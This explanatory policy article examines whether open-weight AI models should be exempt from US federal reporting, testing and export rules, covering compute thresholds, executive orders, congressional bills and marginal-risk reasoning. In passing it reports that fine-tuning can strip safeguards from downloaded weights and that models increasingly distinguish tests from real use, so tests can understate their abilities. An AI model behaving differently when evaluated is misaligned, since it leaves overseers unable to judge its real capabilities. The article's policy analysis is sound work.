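# Should open-weight AI models be exempt from US federal reporting and restriction rules?

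## What are open weights, and what would an exemption exempt them from?

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. Examples include Meta's Llama models, DeepSeek's R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss. The developer of a closed model, such as those behind Anthropic's Claude, keeps the parameters to itself. Since 2023, US officials and members of Congress have issued, withdrawn and proposed rules for the most powerful models. Some require developers to report on a model, and some limit its release or export. Companies, researchers and officials disagree about whether open-weight models should be exempt.

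The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) is a review of the science with advisers from more than 30 countries and international bodies. It notes that governments could hold some open-weight models to special requirements, such as more rigorous testing before release, or excuse them from duties that closed models carry, such as regulatory reporting.

### What a download gives its owner

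A language model's weights are the billions of numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. Training runs the model over trillions of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and adjusts the weights a little at a time to improve its predictions. Anyone who has the weights and a fairly short program to run them has a working copy of the model. Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, but copying its weights costs almost nothing.

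Users of a closed model don't get this file. They type into an app, or send requests from other software through an application programming interface (API), and the developer's servers return an answer. The developer can log or filter requests, close a user's account, or change the model at any time.

Someone who downloads the weights can run the model without the developer knowing. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which studied open weights in 2024 under a presidential order, cites healthcare and finance as fields where this matters, because confidential data never has to reach the developer. The developer also cannot watch for misuse. Privacy is less complete for the largest models, because they tend to run on commercial data-centre hardware, which still involves a cloud company.

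Anyone who downloads the weights can also change the model. Fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of new examples, can teach it a neglected language or a legal drafting style. Quantization stores the weights at lower precision, pruning deletes some of them, and merging combines several models into one. All of this takes far less money and skill than training a model from nothing. Fine-tuning can also remove safeguards, which are the training, filters and monitoring that developers use to stop a model from helping with harmful requests. The safeguards on closed models can fail too, because users find wordings that get past them and some companies sell fine-tuning through their API. But the company that runs a closed model can see how people are using it and fix a weakness for all users at once.

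Finally, a developer cannot recall open weights once other people have downloaded them. The French company Mistral AI released its Mixtral 8x7B model through BitTorrent, a file-sharing system with no central party that could take the file down. Hosting sites such as Hugging Face can delete a model, which Bengio and colleagues think deters many casual bad actors, but this does not remove copies people already have. A developer who finds a flaw also cannot make anyone install the corrected version. A business that has built a product on the model will see this permanence as a benefit, because no supplier can take the model away.

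### Open weights and open source

People often call all of these models "open source", and most of them are not. The Open Source Initiative, the body that maintains the standard definition of open-source software, published a definition for AI that requires freedom to use, study, modify and share the system for any purpose. To make those freedoms real, a developer has to release three things:

- the weights;
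- the complete code used to train and run the model;
- enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system.

Releasing weights alone does not meet this test. Llama also fails it, because Meta attaches restrictive licence terms and does not publish the training code. BLOOM, a model from the BigScience research collaboration, comes closer. Its weights, data and code are all available, but its licence restricts some uses. Developers on the closed side also have intermediate options. They can give weights to vetted researchers only, or release a model in stages to larger and larger groups.

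A statute that exempted "open-source AI" as the Initiative defines it would leave out Llama and most of the other models in the dispute, while one that exempted open weights would cover models whose training data nobody outside the company has seen. A fully open-source release discloses much of what an official would want to know about how the developer built the model. Weights alone let outsiders test the model, but they don't include a record of what went into training or what the developer's own safety tests found.

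### Reports, tests and limits

Federal rules for powerful models can require three different things, and the word "exemption" tends to blur them.

A reporting rule makes the developer tell the government or the public about a model, its tests or its accidents, but the developer doesn't need permission to go ahead. One example is the FRONTIER Act, a House bill that LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists as pending in committee. It would require a developer to publish a report on each covered model's intended uses and risk assessments by the day of deployment, and to report a serious safety incident within 72 hours.

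Testing before release means someone other than the developer examines the model first. The executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (June 2, 2026) set up a voluntary version in which developers can give the government access to certain models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive them.

A restriction rule can delay, forbid or set conditions on a release or an export. One example is an export licence. Another is the FRONTIER Act's emergency orders, which would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model's deployment after finding an imminent catastrophic risk, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office.

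A testing requirement works like a reporting rule if the developer may release the model whatever the testers find, though testing is more intrusive and probably more informative than a report. It works as a restriction if release is unlawful until the developer has gone through the test. A 2025 bill took this second approach, prohibiting deployment of a covered model, including open-source release, unless the developer was complying with a federal evaluation programme, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*.

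A model can be exempt from one of these duties but not the others, and several federal schemes have treated them separately. *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025), from the Commerce Department's export-control bureau (BIS), announced a licence requirement for exporting the weights of the most advanced closed models and exempted open-weight models from this restriction. The exemption did not affect the separate duty, then in force, to report to the Commerce Department on models above the same size.

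The August 2026 framework that grew out of the June order excuses open-weight models from something else. The White House has not published it, but Tech Brew's *The White House sets open weights free* reported that it covers only closed models, and Hess (2026), in *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review*, described the exemption as one for open-weight models made by US companies. What those companies escape is a test, and a voluntary one. The order also disclaims any mandatory licensing of new models, but the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) points out that this clause does not speak to export controls. A model could therefore sit outside the testing scheme and still need a licence to leave the country, if the Commerce Department wrote such a rule. (It withdrew the January 2025 one within months.)

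NTIA's 2024 advice separated the duties the other way round. According to the Benton Institute's summary, *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, the government should not restrict open weights for now but should gather evidence about them, if appropriate by compelling audits and disclosures. Developers would stay free to release open models but might still have to report. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) goes further in this direction. The bill lists releasing a model's weights as an example of a "substantial modification", which would oblige the developer to publish a new report. Opening a previously closed model could therefore create a reporting duty.

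A person can therefore consistently favour an exemption from restriction rules and oppose one from reporting rules. An argument that succeeds against requiring a licence may be very weak against requiring the developer to file a form on the day of release.

### Which models a rule covers

Each of these rules covers only some models, and lawmakers have mostly used either computing power or measured ability to decide which.

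A compute threshold covers a model because of the amount of arithmetic that went into training it. The unit is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, and the usual American line is 10^26 of them, or a hundred million billion billion. (The European Union's AI Act presumes "systemic risk" at 10^25.) For a language model there is a simple estimate of the total:

C = 6ND

Here C is the training compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters active for each token, and D is the number of tokens in training. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, a methods page from a research group that keeps a database of AI models, shows where the 6 comes from. Processing one token takes roughly one multiplication and one addition for each parameter, or 2 operations. Training also requires working backwards through the model to calculate how each weight should change, which takes about twice as much arithmetic,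 or 4 more operations. If the developer goes over the same data more than once, D counts every pass.

Take a model with 100 billion active parameters and 20 trillion training tokens:

C = 6 × (100 × 10^9) × (20 × 10^12) = 1.2 × 10^25

That is about one eighth of the 10^26 threshold. To reach it, the developer would need about 167 trillion tokens with the same number of active parameters (10^26 ÷ (6 × 10^11) ≈ 1.67 × 10^14), or about 830 billion active parameters with the same 20 trillion tokens.

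The calculation counts only active parameters, those used for a given token, so a model's file size is a poor guide to whether a rule applies. Many recent models use a design called mixture of experts, in which each token passes through only a few parts of the network. Such a model might have a trillion parameters but use 100 billion for any one token, and its training compute would be the 1.2 × 10^25 just calculated. A trillion-parameter model that used all its parameters for every token would take 1.2 × 10^26 on the same data, which is over the threshold.

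With open weights, anyone can count N from the download, but only the developer knows D unless it publishes the figure. Without D, analysts estimate training compute from the number of chips, the days they ran, their peak speed and a guess at how much of that speed the developer achieved (typically 30 to 50 percent). Epoch AI considers its best estimates accurate to within a factor of three either way and its most speculative ones to within a factor of about 31. The example model would stay well under 10^26 with a factor of three, but a factor of 31 would put its upper bound at nearly four times that threshold. The formula also leaves out computing done after the main training run, such as reinforcement learning, which the FRONTIER Act would count.

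Compute is an attractive measure because a developer can calculate the total before training begins, without testing anything. The law firm Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* explains that the Commerce Department treated training compute as a reasonable proxy for performance when it wrote its export rule. But the department did not rely on compute alone, and left closed models above 10^26 operations uncontrolled if they were less powerful than the best open-weight models.

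The June 2026 order uses a capability threshold, which covers a model based on what it can do in tests. The order calls for a classified process to measure a model's cyber abilities, such as finding and exploiting software flaws. The director of the National Security Agency then decides whether the results make the model a "covered frontier model". The definition does not depend on how much computing went into the model.

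Such a threshold can catch a model that a compute threshold misses, because ability no longer depends on training compute alone. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists better data, better optimisation and new architectures as ways to raise ability without more compute, and recommends using compute mainly as an initial filter. A developer can also have a finished model do more work on each question, by reasoning longer or by trying many answers and keeping the best. In an example from Ansari's *Beyond Training* (2026), a capability that would take 10^26 operations of training in a model that answers in one pass might need only 10^24 in a model that does this extra work. The figures are hypothetical, but there is little doubt that more work per question can make up for some training compute. Fine-tuning can also raise ability with little extra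 compute. If a team fine-tuned the 1.2 × 10^25 model above on examples of breaking into computer networks, the training total would barely change, but the model might go from harmless to dangerous on a cyber test.

Capability thresholds are also hard to apply. Nobody knows whether a model is covered until someone tests it, and if the threshold is classified, the developer can't determine this alone. Tests can also underestimate a model's capabilities, since models now distinguish tests from real use more often, according to Bengio and colleagues. Open weights make testing harder still, because strangers will fine-tune the model and connect it to new tools after release. A careful tester has to try those modifications beforehand and will probably not think of all of them.

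### The grounds in dispute

Defenders of an exemption argue that most open releases have low marginal risk, meaning they add little to the danger already posed by existing models and other technologies. Opponents reply that anyone can strip the safeguards from downloaded weights and nobody can recall them, though some people conclude from the same facts that reviewing such a model would be futile. The two sides also disagree about whether the government would learn enough from reporting to justify the burden on developers, some of which are small or non-profit. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a letter that Amazon, Meta, NVIDIA and OpenAI also signed, makes an economic case based on cost, competition and customers' control over their own systems, while conceding "real and distinct risks". A related fear is that rules on American open models would let cheaper Chinese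 ones dominate the market. Some lawyers also argue that the Constitution protects the publication of weights as speech, or that export law already excludes published material from its controls.

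## How have federal rules treated open weights since 2023?

Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, the first federal rule for powerful AI models, required developers to report on large models whether their weights were open or closed. It lasted less than fifteen months. In January 2025 the Commerce Department wrote an export rule that exempted open weights, but abandoned it before companies had to comply. The exemption now under debate is part of a voluntary testing scheme from August 2026, whose text the White House has kept private.

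| Date | Measure | What it asks of developers | Models covered | Open weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | Executive Order 14110 (revoked January 2025) | Reports to the Commerce Department | Over 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for mainly biological data | Covered |
| September 2024 | Proposed reporting rule (never finalised) | Quarterly reports | Over 10^26 operations | Covered |
| January 2025 | Export rule (abandoned May 2025) | A licence to export weights | Closed models over 10^26 operations | Exempt |
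| June 2, 2026 | Executive Order 14409 | Voluntary testing before release | Classified cyber threshold | Not mentioned |
| June 12, 2026 | Export controls on Anthropic | Limits on access to two models | Mythos and Fable | Not at issue, as both are closed |
| August 2026 | Unpublished framework under Order 14409 | Voluntary testing before release | Top closed US models, according to press reports | Exempt, according to press reports |

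### Reporting under the 2023 order

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War statute that lets the government demand information from industry. A company that was training a sufficiently large model, or intended to, had to tell the Commerce Department its plans for the training run, who held the weights, and how it protected them. It also had to report how the model performed in red-team tests, in which testers try to get harmful behaviour out of it. The order set the threshold at 10^26 operations until the department could define a better one. Models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, had a much lower threshold of 10^23. Owners of very large computing clusters had a separate reporting duty.

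The order did not exempt open weights from these requirements. An exemption would have been awkward to write because the duty applied to training, and a developer may not decide whether to publish a model until it has trained and tested it. The order's definition of a model of concern also disregarded safeguards, so a model with dangerous abilities counted even if its developer had trained it to refuse dangerous requests. That is sensible for weights that other people can modify.

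Another part of the order treated open weights as a separate policy question. It cited the benefits to innovation and the danger that users would remove safeguards, and it asked for a study, which became NTIA's July 2024 report. Biden's order required reports about all large models immediately but put off deciding whether to restrict open ones.

In practice the threshold was higher than any open-weight model of the period is known to have reached. Meta's largest, Llama 3.1 405B, has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

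C = 6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25

That is a little over a third of 10^26. The order legally covered open weights, but the public record doesn't show an open release that triggered the reporting duty. The order's fifteen months in force are therefore poor evidence of how reporting would affect open developers.

In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed to turn its requests into a standing regulation. Each quarter, a US company or individual would have had to notify the department of any training run above 10^26 operations that was under way or planned for the next six months. They would then have had 30 days to answer the department's questions. The proposal had no exception for open weights. It applied only to US persons, so a Chinese developer such as DeepSeek could have published a model of any size without reporting.

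### The export rule of January 2025

The Commerce Department announced its next rule, a restriction called the AI diffusion framework, on January 13, 2025, a week before the change of administration. Most of the rule concerned advanced chips, but it also put model weights under export control for the first time. A company would have needed a licence to send the weights of a closed model trained with more than 10^26 operations to any other country, with an exception for companies based in the United States and a group of close allies.

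The department gave two reasons for leaving published weights out of the rule. The best open-weight models were less capable than the best closed ones, partly because developers had trained them with less computing power and partly because the companies behind closed models kept their better methods secret. The department and other agencies had also concluded that, for the time being, the economic and social benefits of open publication outweighed the risks.

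Both reasons depend on the state of the field in January 2025, and neither is a principle that published weights should be free from control. The first became harder to defend a week after the announcement, when DeepSeek published R1, an open-weight model that came close to OpenAI's best public model on mathematics and programming tests.

The rule also left closed models uncontrolled if they were weaker than the best open-weight model. This makes sense for an export control, because there's little point in stopping a company from exporting a model weaker than those foreigners can already download. But every advance in open weights, including a Chinese one, would have loosened the rule on closed models. The department would eventually have had to decide whether to let this continue or to control open weights too.

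### The reversals of 2025

It never had to make that decision, because President Trump revoked Biden's Executive Order 14110 on January 20, 2025. Three days later he ordered agencies to identify what they had done under it and to suspend, revise or rescind anything that conflicted with the new policy. The department never finalised the proposed reporting rule, which had rested on the revoked order.

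On May 13, two days before companies had to start complying with the export rule, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule and told its enforcement staff not to apply it. Its stated objections were that the rule burdened American companies and offended countries that the chip rules had placed in a second tier; neither objection concerned open weights. Dropping the rule also removed its written exemption for open weights, but open developers lost nothing because the licence requirement was gone too.

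In July 2025 the administration's AI Action Plan encouraged open-weight models and left developers to choose between open and closed releases. The plan was a policy statement and would not have stopped the government from regulating later. Then, for about a year, there was no federal reporting or restriction rule aimed at powerful models, so there was nothing to exempt open-weight models from.

### Executive Order 14409

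The administration changed course after April 2026, when Anthropic announced that its Mythos model was unusually good at breaking into computer systems. The White House issued Executive Order 14409 on June 2. In the first part, which covers the defence of government and civilian networks, it asks officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities obtain AI tools for security. The second part sets up the voluntary testing scheme.

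The order does not mention open weights. It refers to "AI models" and "AI developers" without qualification, so on the text alone, an open-weight model that is good enough at hacking would count as a covered frontier model.

The procedure seems to have been designed with closed models in mind. After the government has had access to the model, "trusted partners" it helped choose use the model to strengthen critical infrastructure before everyone else gets it. A company that sells access through its own servers can release a model in these stages quite easily. An open-weight developer could do the same by delaying the download until the partners had finished, so the procedure could include open weights too. The head start for defenders would arguably be worth more in that case, since attackers would get the full model on the day of publication.

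The order's disclaimer of mandatory licensing covers the "development, publication, release, or distribution" of new models, which is broad enough to include an open release. But the disclaimer applies to only one section of the order, and a later clause preserves any authority other laws already give federal departments.

### Export controls on Mythos and Fable

Ten days later, on June 12, the Commerce Department used such an authority to apply export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and Anthropic removed them from public access, according to *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* from the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank critical of the administration. Export controls don't forbid sales to Americans, but Anthropic presumably had no reliable way to keep foreign users out of a service open to the public.

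Two weeks later OpenAI limited its GPT-5.6 model to a small group of partners, and said publicly that the government had asked it to. Early in July the administration approved a broad launch. In the Center's interpretation, the United States now has a de facto licensing system, and the requirements of Biden's order were small in comparison.

All of these models are closed, and none of these events tested how the government would treat open weights. They do affect how much an exemption from the voluntary scheme would matter to open-weight developers. It would make little difference if companies could refuse to take part without consequence. But if refusing might lead to an export control, the scheme is close to a restriction, and an exemption would spare developers from it. The exemption would not protect them from the export control itself, which comes from a different law.

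The government could interrupt access to Fable after its launch because Anthropic still held the weights. To block access to an open-weight model, officials would have to act before the weights were published, and an exemption from testing removes their most obvious chance to learn that they should.

### The unpublished August framework

Administration officials showed the finished framework to AI companies at a meeting on August 4. Forlini (2026), in *White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, reported the same day that only a select group of companies would know the details. The public therefore knows how the framework treats open weights only through press reports, which rely mostly on anonymous sources.

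The evidence for the exemption is fairly strong. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) cites three people familiar with the policy who said the vetting would not apply to open-source or open-weight models, and other outlets heard the same from their own sources. The administration has not published its reason. Dahlkamp and colleagues mention that open models do not yet match the top American ones, but this is their own observation and may not be the government's argument.

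Accounts of the scope differ slightly. Dahlkamp and colleagues describe an exemption for open models in general, while Hess describes one for American open models only. Both could be right if the framework covers only closed, proprietary American models with state-of-the-art cyber abilities, as China's state news agency, Xinhua, reports in its summary of the American coverage, *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026). A Chinese open-weight model would then be excluded both because it is open and because it is Chinese. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) points out that the review therefore seems to miss the open releases that worry Washington most, those from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI. A voluntary American scheme could hardly have compelled those companies to take part anyway. In July, Washington was also weighing a ban on Chinese AI models, according to Tom's Hardware's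 *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open weights letter*.

Xinhua, relaying the *Wall Street Journal*, reports that the covered companies and the White House could interpret "state-of-the-art" differently, though OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would very probably have to submit models. Fortune adds that the government asked for versions as close to launch as possible and that officials from several agencies would run the review together. Companies working with open weights were unsure whether they could submit a model voluntarily. This is a gap in the scheme, because a developer exempt from submitting models might well still want the government's classified tests before an irrevocable release.

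The exemption also looks provisional. Officials told the companies at the August 4 meeting that they were considering adding open-weight models to the framework, according to people familiar with the meeting (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models*). Xinhua also reports that exempt models might face review if their capabilities jumped. Both accounts suggest that officials were exempting open weights because of the models' capabilities in August, much as the Commerce Department had done in its export rule.

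Defenders of the secrecy cite national security and say the document is still changing. Critics from both parties answer that the government could classify the cyber tests and still publish the procedure. Sam Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, filed a freedom-of-information request for the framework, arguing that a final agency decision is a public record. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reports that open-source developers were largely absent from the preview, so many of the people who benefit from the exemption haven't seen its terms and can't tell how long it will last or what might end it.

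The text was still private on September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. It remained so on October 13, when Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, listed the question of which models it covers among those without a public answer. (Conner also wrote the Center for American Progress article, so the two are not independent judgements.)

### What the bills in Congress would do

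The bills before Congress would be binding, and most of them have a public text. One of them contains an exemption for open models.

| Bill | What it would require | Models covered | Open weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Reports from all covered developers, audits for larger ones, emergency suspensions | Over 10^26 operations | Covered; publishing weights can trigger a new report |
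| AI Foundation Model Transparency Act | Disclosures to the public and the Federal Trade Commission | Any of four tests, including 10^26 operations or 10 million monthly downloads | "Fully open-source" models exempt, other open-weight models covered |
| AI Incident Reporting Act | Reports within seven days | Thresholds for the Commerce Department to set | Covered, including some people who fine-tune |
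| Senate draft (September 2026) | A duty to prevent catastrophic risks, with federal power to block a release | "Most advanced" models, according to Reuters | No published text |

#### The FRONTIER Act

This is the most detailed of the bills, and its requirements increase with the developer's size. Anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations must file the deployment and incident reports. Rep. Lori Trahan's office describes two higher tiers, based on revenue and AI spending over the previous 36 months. A developer with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending must also publish a safety framework, register with the Commerce Department and pay for an independent audit every year. A developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending must hire a government-licensed organisation to assess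 its safety work at least every six months.

The lowest tier has no minimum revenue, so a non-profit that crossed the compute threshold would have to file both kinds of report. The penalty can reach $1 million for each day of a violation. Registration falls between a reporting rule and a restriction rule. A company in the middle tier may not develop or deploy a covered model without a current statement on file, but it only has to file the statement and pay a fee, not get officials to approve the model.

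None of the tiers depends on whether the weights are open. The bill before the U.S. House of Representatives defines deployment as making a model available for "use, modification, copying, or combination with other software", so publishing weights counts as deployment. A new model released openly would need a report from the start. If a closed model is opened later, the "substantial modification" clause covers the change only if it also calls for a fresh assessment of catastrophic risk. The Commerce Department would have 180 days to write the criteria, and it could decide that opening an old and fairly weak model doesn't qualify.

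One provision exempts public weights by requiring the safety framework to explain only how the developer protects its "nonpublic" weights from theft or tampering. The incident rules have no matching exception. They list unauthorised access to weights, unauthorised modification of weights and loss of control over a model as reportable events. Unauthorised access is hardly possible when anyone may download the weights. Unauthorised modification or loss of control could happen on a stranger's computer, but the reporting deadline starts only when the developer learns of the facts, and it may never learn of them.

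The bill is less clear about people who build on someone else's model. Its count of training compute includes both the original training run and any later fine-tuning that a developer applies to an earlier model. Suppose a start-up downloads an open-weight model trained with 1.2 × 10^26 operations and adds 10^24 of its own. The start-up's share is one hundredth of the threshold, but the total is 1.21 × 10^26, so the wording seems to make the result a frontier model. Whether the start-up also becomes a frontier developer, with its own report to publish, depends on whether a court would say that it "trained" the model. This may be the bill's most important ambiguity for open-weight developers and their customers, and one added sentence could resolve it.

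The bill would let the Commerce Department raise the compute threshold of 10^26 operations by regulation but not lower it. Later open models might reach dangerous abilities with less compute, and Congress would have to pass another law to cover them.

The bill restricts models through emergency orders. A provisional order lasts up to 45 days and a final one 90, with renewals if the Secretary of Commerce makes a new finding each time. By default, an order also covers fine-tuned, quantized, pruned or merged versions of the model, and later models trained substantially on its outputs. But it binds only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who knowingly act in concert with them. Someone unconnected to the developer who has already downloaded the weights and is working alone would apparently not be bound, even if the order covers their modified version. An order could therefore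 stop a developer from releasing a model's weights or continuing to distribute them, but it would do little about copies that other people already hold.

The bill would also make this procedure the only way for any federal official, including the President, to restrict a developer's model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. If the bill had been law in June, the Commerce Department could not have used export controls against Anthropic on that ground, though it might have cited a different one. Open-weight developers would gain the same protection, along with a hearing within weeks and review by a federal court. Under a secret framework, they have neither the hearing nor the court review, whether or not they are exempt.

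#### An exemption for "fully open-source" models

The *AI Foundation Model Transparency Act of 2026*, a U.S. House bill from Rep. Don Beyer of Virginia, would exempt "a fully open-source model" from its reporting rules. The Federal Trade Commission would write those rules, which would require developers to describe their training data, their computing power, the model's known risks and its performance in tests, including on questions about weapons and cyberattacks.

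The bill doesn't define the phrase. Under the Open Source Initiative's definition of open source, developers of most open-weight models would still have to report. Other provisions support this narrow reading. The bill covers a developer if people download its model more than 10 million times a month, a test that would be nearly pointless if every downloadable model were exempt. It also explicitly covers non-profits. Still, a company whose licence uses the words "open source" would have reason to argue for the broad reading.

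The narrow exemption has an obvious rationale, since a fully open-source release already discloses much of what the rules would require. But the exemption also covers the model's answers to test questions about biological weapons, which can't be found in the code or training data. Outsiders could run such tests themselves, but only after the release and at their own expense.

The bill is clearer than the FRONTIER Act about models built on other models. A covered developer that adapts another covered developer's model would link to the original disclosure, if that disclosure complied, and report only on what it had significantly changed.

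#### Incidents and abilities

The *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill from Rep. Nathaniel Moran of Texas, has no exemption for open weights. The Commerce Department would set thresholds, based on capability or other criteria, and developers of covered models would have seven days to report certain events. Besides accidents, they would have to report that a model could materially help someone attack critical infrastructure or obtain a chemical or biological weapon, even if nobody had tried to use it that way.

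The duty can also fall on people other than the original developer, because anyone whose fine-tuning pushes a model over a threshold becomes a covered developer. This addresses a weakness of compute thresholds, which barely account for fine-tuning, and puts the duty on the person most likely to know what the modified model can do. A small team working on downloaded weights could therefore face penalties of up to $2 million a day for failing to report an ability it had reasonable grounds to believe the model had.

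In return, the bill would keep the reports confidential. With narrow exceptions, the government could not use them to regulate the developer or bring a case against it, but it could still act on them to prevent a threat to national security or public safety. If an open developer reported a dangerous ability before publishing a model, the government might intervene, but the bill itself would give it no power to block the release.

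#### The Senate draft and the AI Kill Switch Act

A draft Senate bill under negotiation would supply that power. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, summarises a Reuters report based on Senate aides, a lobbyist and another person familiar with the talks. Developers of the most advanced models would owe a duty of care, meaning they would have to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of a model it judged unsafe, and the developer could challenge the decision in federal court. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) adds that the Commerce Secretary might be able to demand proof of the reasonable steps a developer was taking.

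The report names Google, Anthropic and OpenAI as the American companies with such models and does not mention open weights. If the final text covered every model above some level of ability, this would be the most serious of the proposals for open-weight developers, because officials could stop them from publishing a model. These developers would also struggle to meet a duty of care that depended on monitoring users after release.

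The AI Kill Switch Act also concerns government power to restrict models. The Center for American Progress groups it with the FRONTIER Act as an early attempt at the problem. It argues that any federal restriction, including one on open-weight models, should come with public disclosure and access to the courts.

#### Where the bills stand

None of these proposals had become law by early December 2026. Three Republicans and three Democrats sponsor the FRONTIER Act, which the U.S. House of Representatives referred to two committees on July 23. An earlier, broader House discussion draft treated open models more as a subject for research, with several cybersecurity studies focused on them, according to *A bipartisan blockbuster bill on AI* from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

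The Senate talks had stalled by late September. Ted Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee, said the committee could not vote on a bill until the session after the November election (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). In October the committee's senior Democrat proposed her own framework for catastrophic risks (Law360, *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*). Any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

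## Is a release acceptable if it adds little to existing risk?

The Commerce Department left open weights out of its 2025 export rule partly on the grounds that more capable closed models already existed. Defenders of open releases make a more general version of this argument. A new model might help someone attack a computer network, but if the attacker could get similar help elsewhere, blocking the release would prevent very little harm.

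### The argument

Marginal risk is the difference between two states of the world:

marginal risk = risk with the release − risk without it

Suppose the chance of a major cyberattack on the power grid next year is 2 percent without a particular release and 2.1 percent with it. The absolute risk is 2.1 percent, but the release's marginal risk is 0.1 percentage points, which is the most the government could remove by blocking it. Marginal risk is also easier to measure. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) point out in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* that catastrophes are too rare to give good estimates of absolute risk, whereas researchers can compare how people perform with and without a model.

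The case against restricting open weights then goes as follows:

1. The government should restrict a release only to prevent harm that would not otherwise happen.
2. The marginal risk of a release measures how much harm of this kind to expect.
3. Most open-weight releases have a low marginal risk, because existing models and other tools offer similar help.
4. Restriction has costs, such as lost research and competition, and these outweigh a small reduction in risk.
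5. Therefore the government should not restrict most open-weight releases.

This conclusion applies to most releases, but an exemption would cover all of them, including models not yet trained. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that the benefits of open models at the frontier probably outweigh their marginal risks, but that this could change with the next generation. Defending a lasting exemption would require arguing either that no future release will be an exception or that officials would be bad at identifying the exceptions.

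### Six steps, applied to software flaws

The standard method for estimating marginal risk comes from Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. The 25 authors came from universities, non-profits and companies, including some that publish or host open models, such as Meta and Hugging Face. They adapted a procedure from computer security and tried it on the threat that attackers would use AI to find flaws in software:

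1. **Identify the threat.** The analyst says who would do what. Here, lone hackers, small groups or states would automate the search for flaws they can exploit.
2. **Describe the existing risk.** Attackers already had fuzzers, which feed a program malformed input until it crashes, and free toolkits such as Metasploit. They also need only one working flaw, while defenders have to deal with all of them.
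3. **Describe the existing defences.** Companies run the same tools on their own software, pay outsiders who report flaws, and put several layers of protection around important systems.
4. **Look for evidence of added risk.** The authors knew of no evidence that malicious users had automated the search with open models. They also doubted that closed models were much safer in this respect, because looking for flaws is normal security work and a company monitoring its users would struggle to pick out the attackers.
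5. **Ask how easily defenders could respond.** Language models had already helped a widely used fuzzer test more code, and defenders have better access to their own systems than attackers do.
6. **State the uncertainties and assumptions.** The analysis assumed that defenders would keep their better access to the best tools, that they would invest in using them, and that more capable models would not dramatically favour attackers.

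They concluded that the marginal risk was low. Following the same steps, they reached the opposite conclusion about fake sexual images of real people. Open image generators let people with no expertise produce pictures of a specific person, and many ran on an iPhone, so the marginal risk was considerable. The available defences were also poor. The method therefore does not automatically favour release.

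The finding about software flaws describes conditions in early 2024, and the assumptions in the sixth step are much less plausible now. If an open-weight model became as good at hacking as Anthropic's Mythos, an analyst would have to redo at least the last three steps. Large technology companies might patch their software in time, but the June 2026 order's provisions for rural hospitals and local utilities suggest that officials didn't expect every defender to keep up.

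Kapoor and colleagues also used the steps to grade seven earlier studies of misuse, and found six incomplete. Some had not described the existing risk, and others had not considered how defences would adapt. On the website of Stanford's AI institute, HAI, Kapoor and colleagues call an MIT study a cautionary tale because it did not compare open models with closed ones or with a web search. If a model gives accurate information about a dangerous virus, an official learns little about marginal risk until someone checks whether the same information is on Wikipedia.

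The method alone is not enough to determine whether to release a model, because it provides no way to weigh marginal risk against marginal benefit. It also covers only known kinds of misuse, and the analysis excludes AI takeover scenarios.

### Small additions accumulate

Imagine that a regulator accepts any release that raises the current level of risk by less than 10 percent. Ten releases follow, and each raises the level by 5 percent:

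1.05^10 ≈ 1.63

Risk has gone up by 63 percent, although every release passed the test easily. If the regulator had compared each release with the level before the series began, the second release would have failed, because two increases of 5 percent compound to 10.25 percent.

The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) calls this the "boiling frog" problem. It recommends that companies or regulators set a stable level of tolerable risk before they judge releases by marginal risk. The 2026 edition by Bengio and colleagues repeats the warning specifically for open-weight releases.

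One reply is that defences improve too. If better security cut the risk by 5 percent after each release, the ten releases would leave it slightly lower than at the start ((1.05 × 0.95)^10 ≈ 0.98). This is possible, but only if defenders improve as fast as developers publish. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) includes this condition in its advice for developers. The framework comes from Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety, and the Chinese developer Z.AI. Under it, the same model can be acceptable or unacceptable depending on how well the society that receives it can absorb the harm. Since published weights reach every country at once, a developer following this advice would presumably have to consider the least prepared country.

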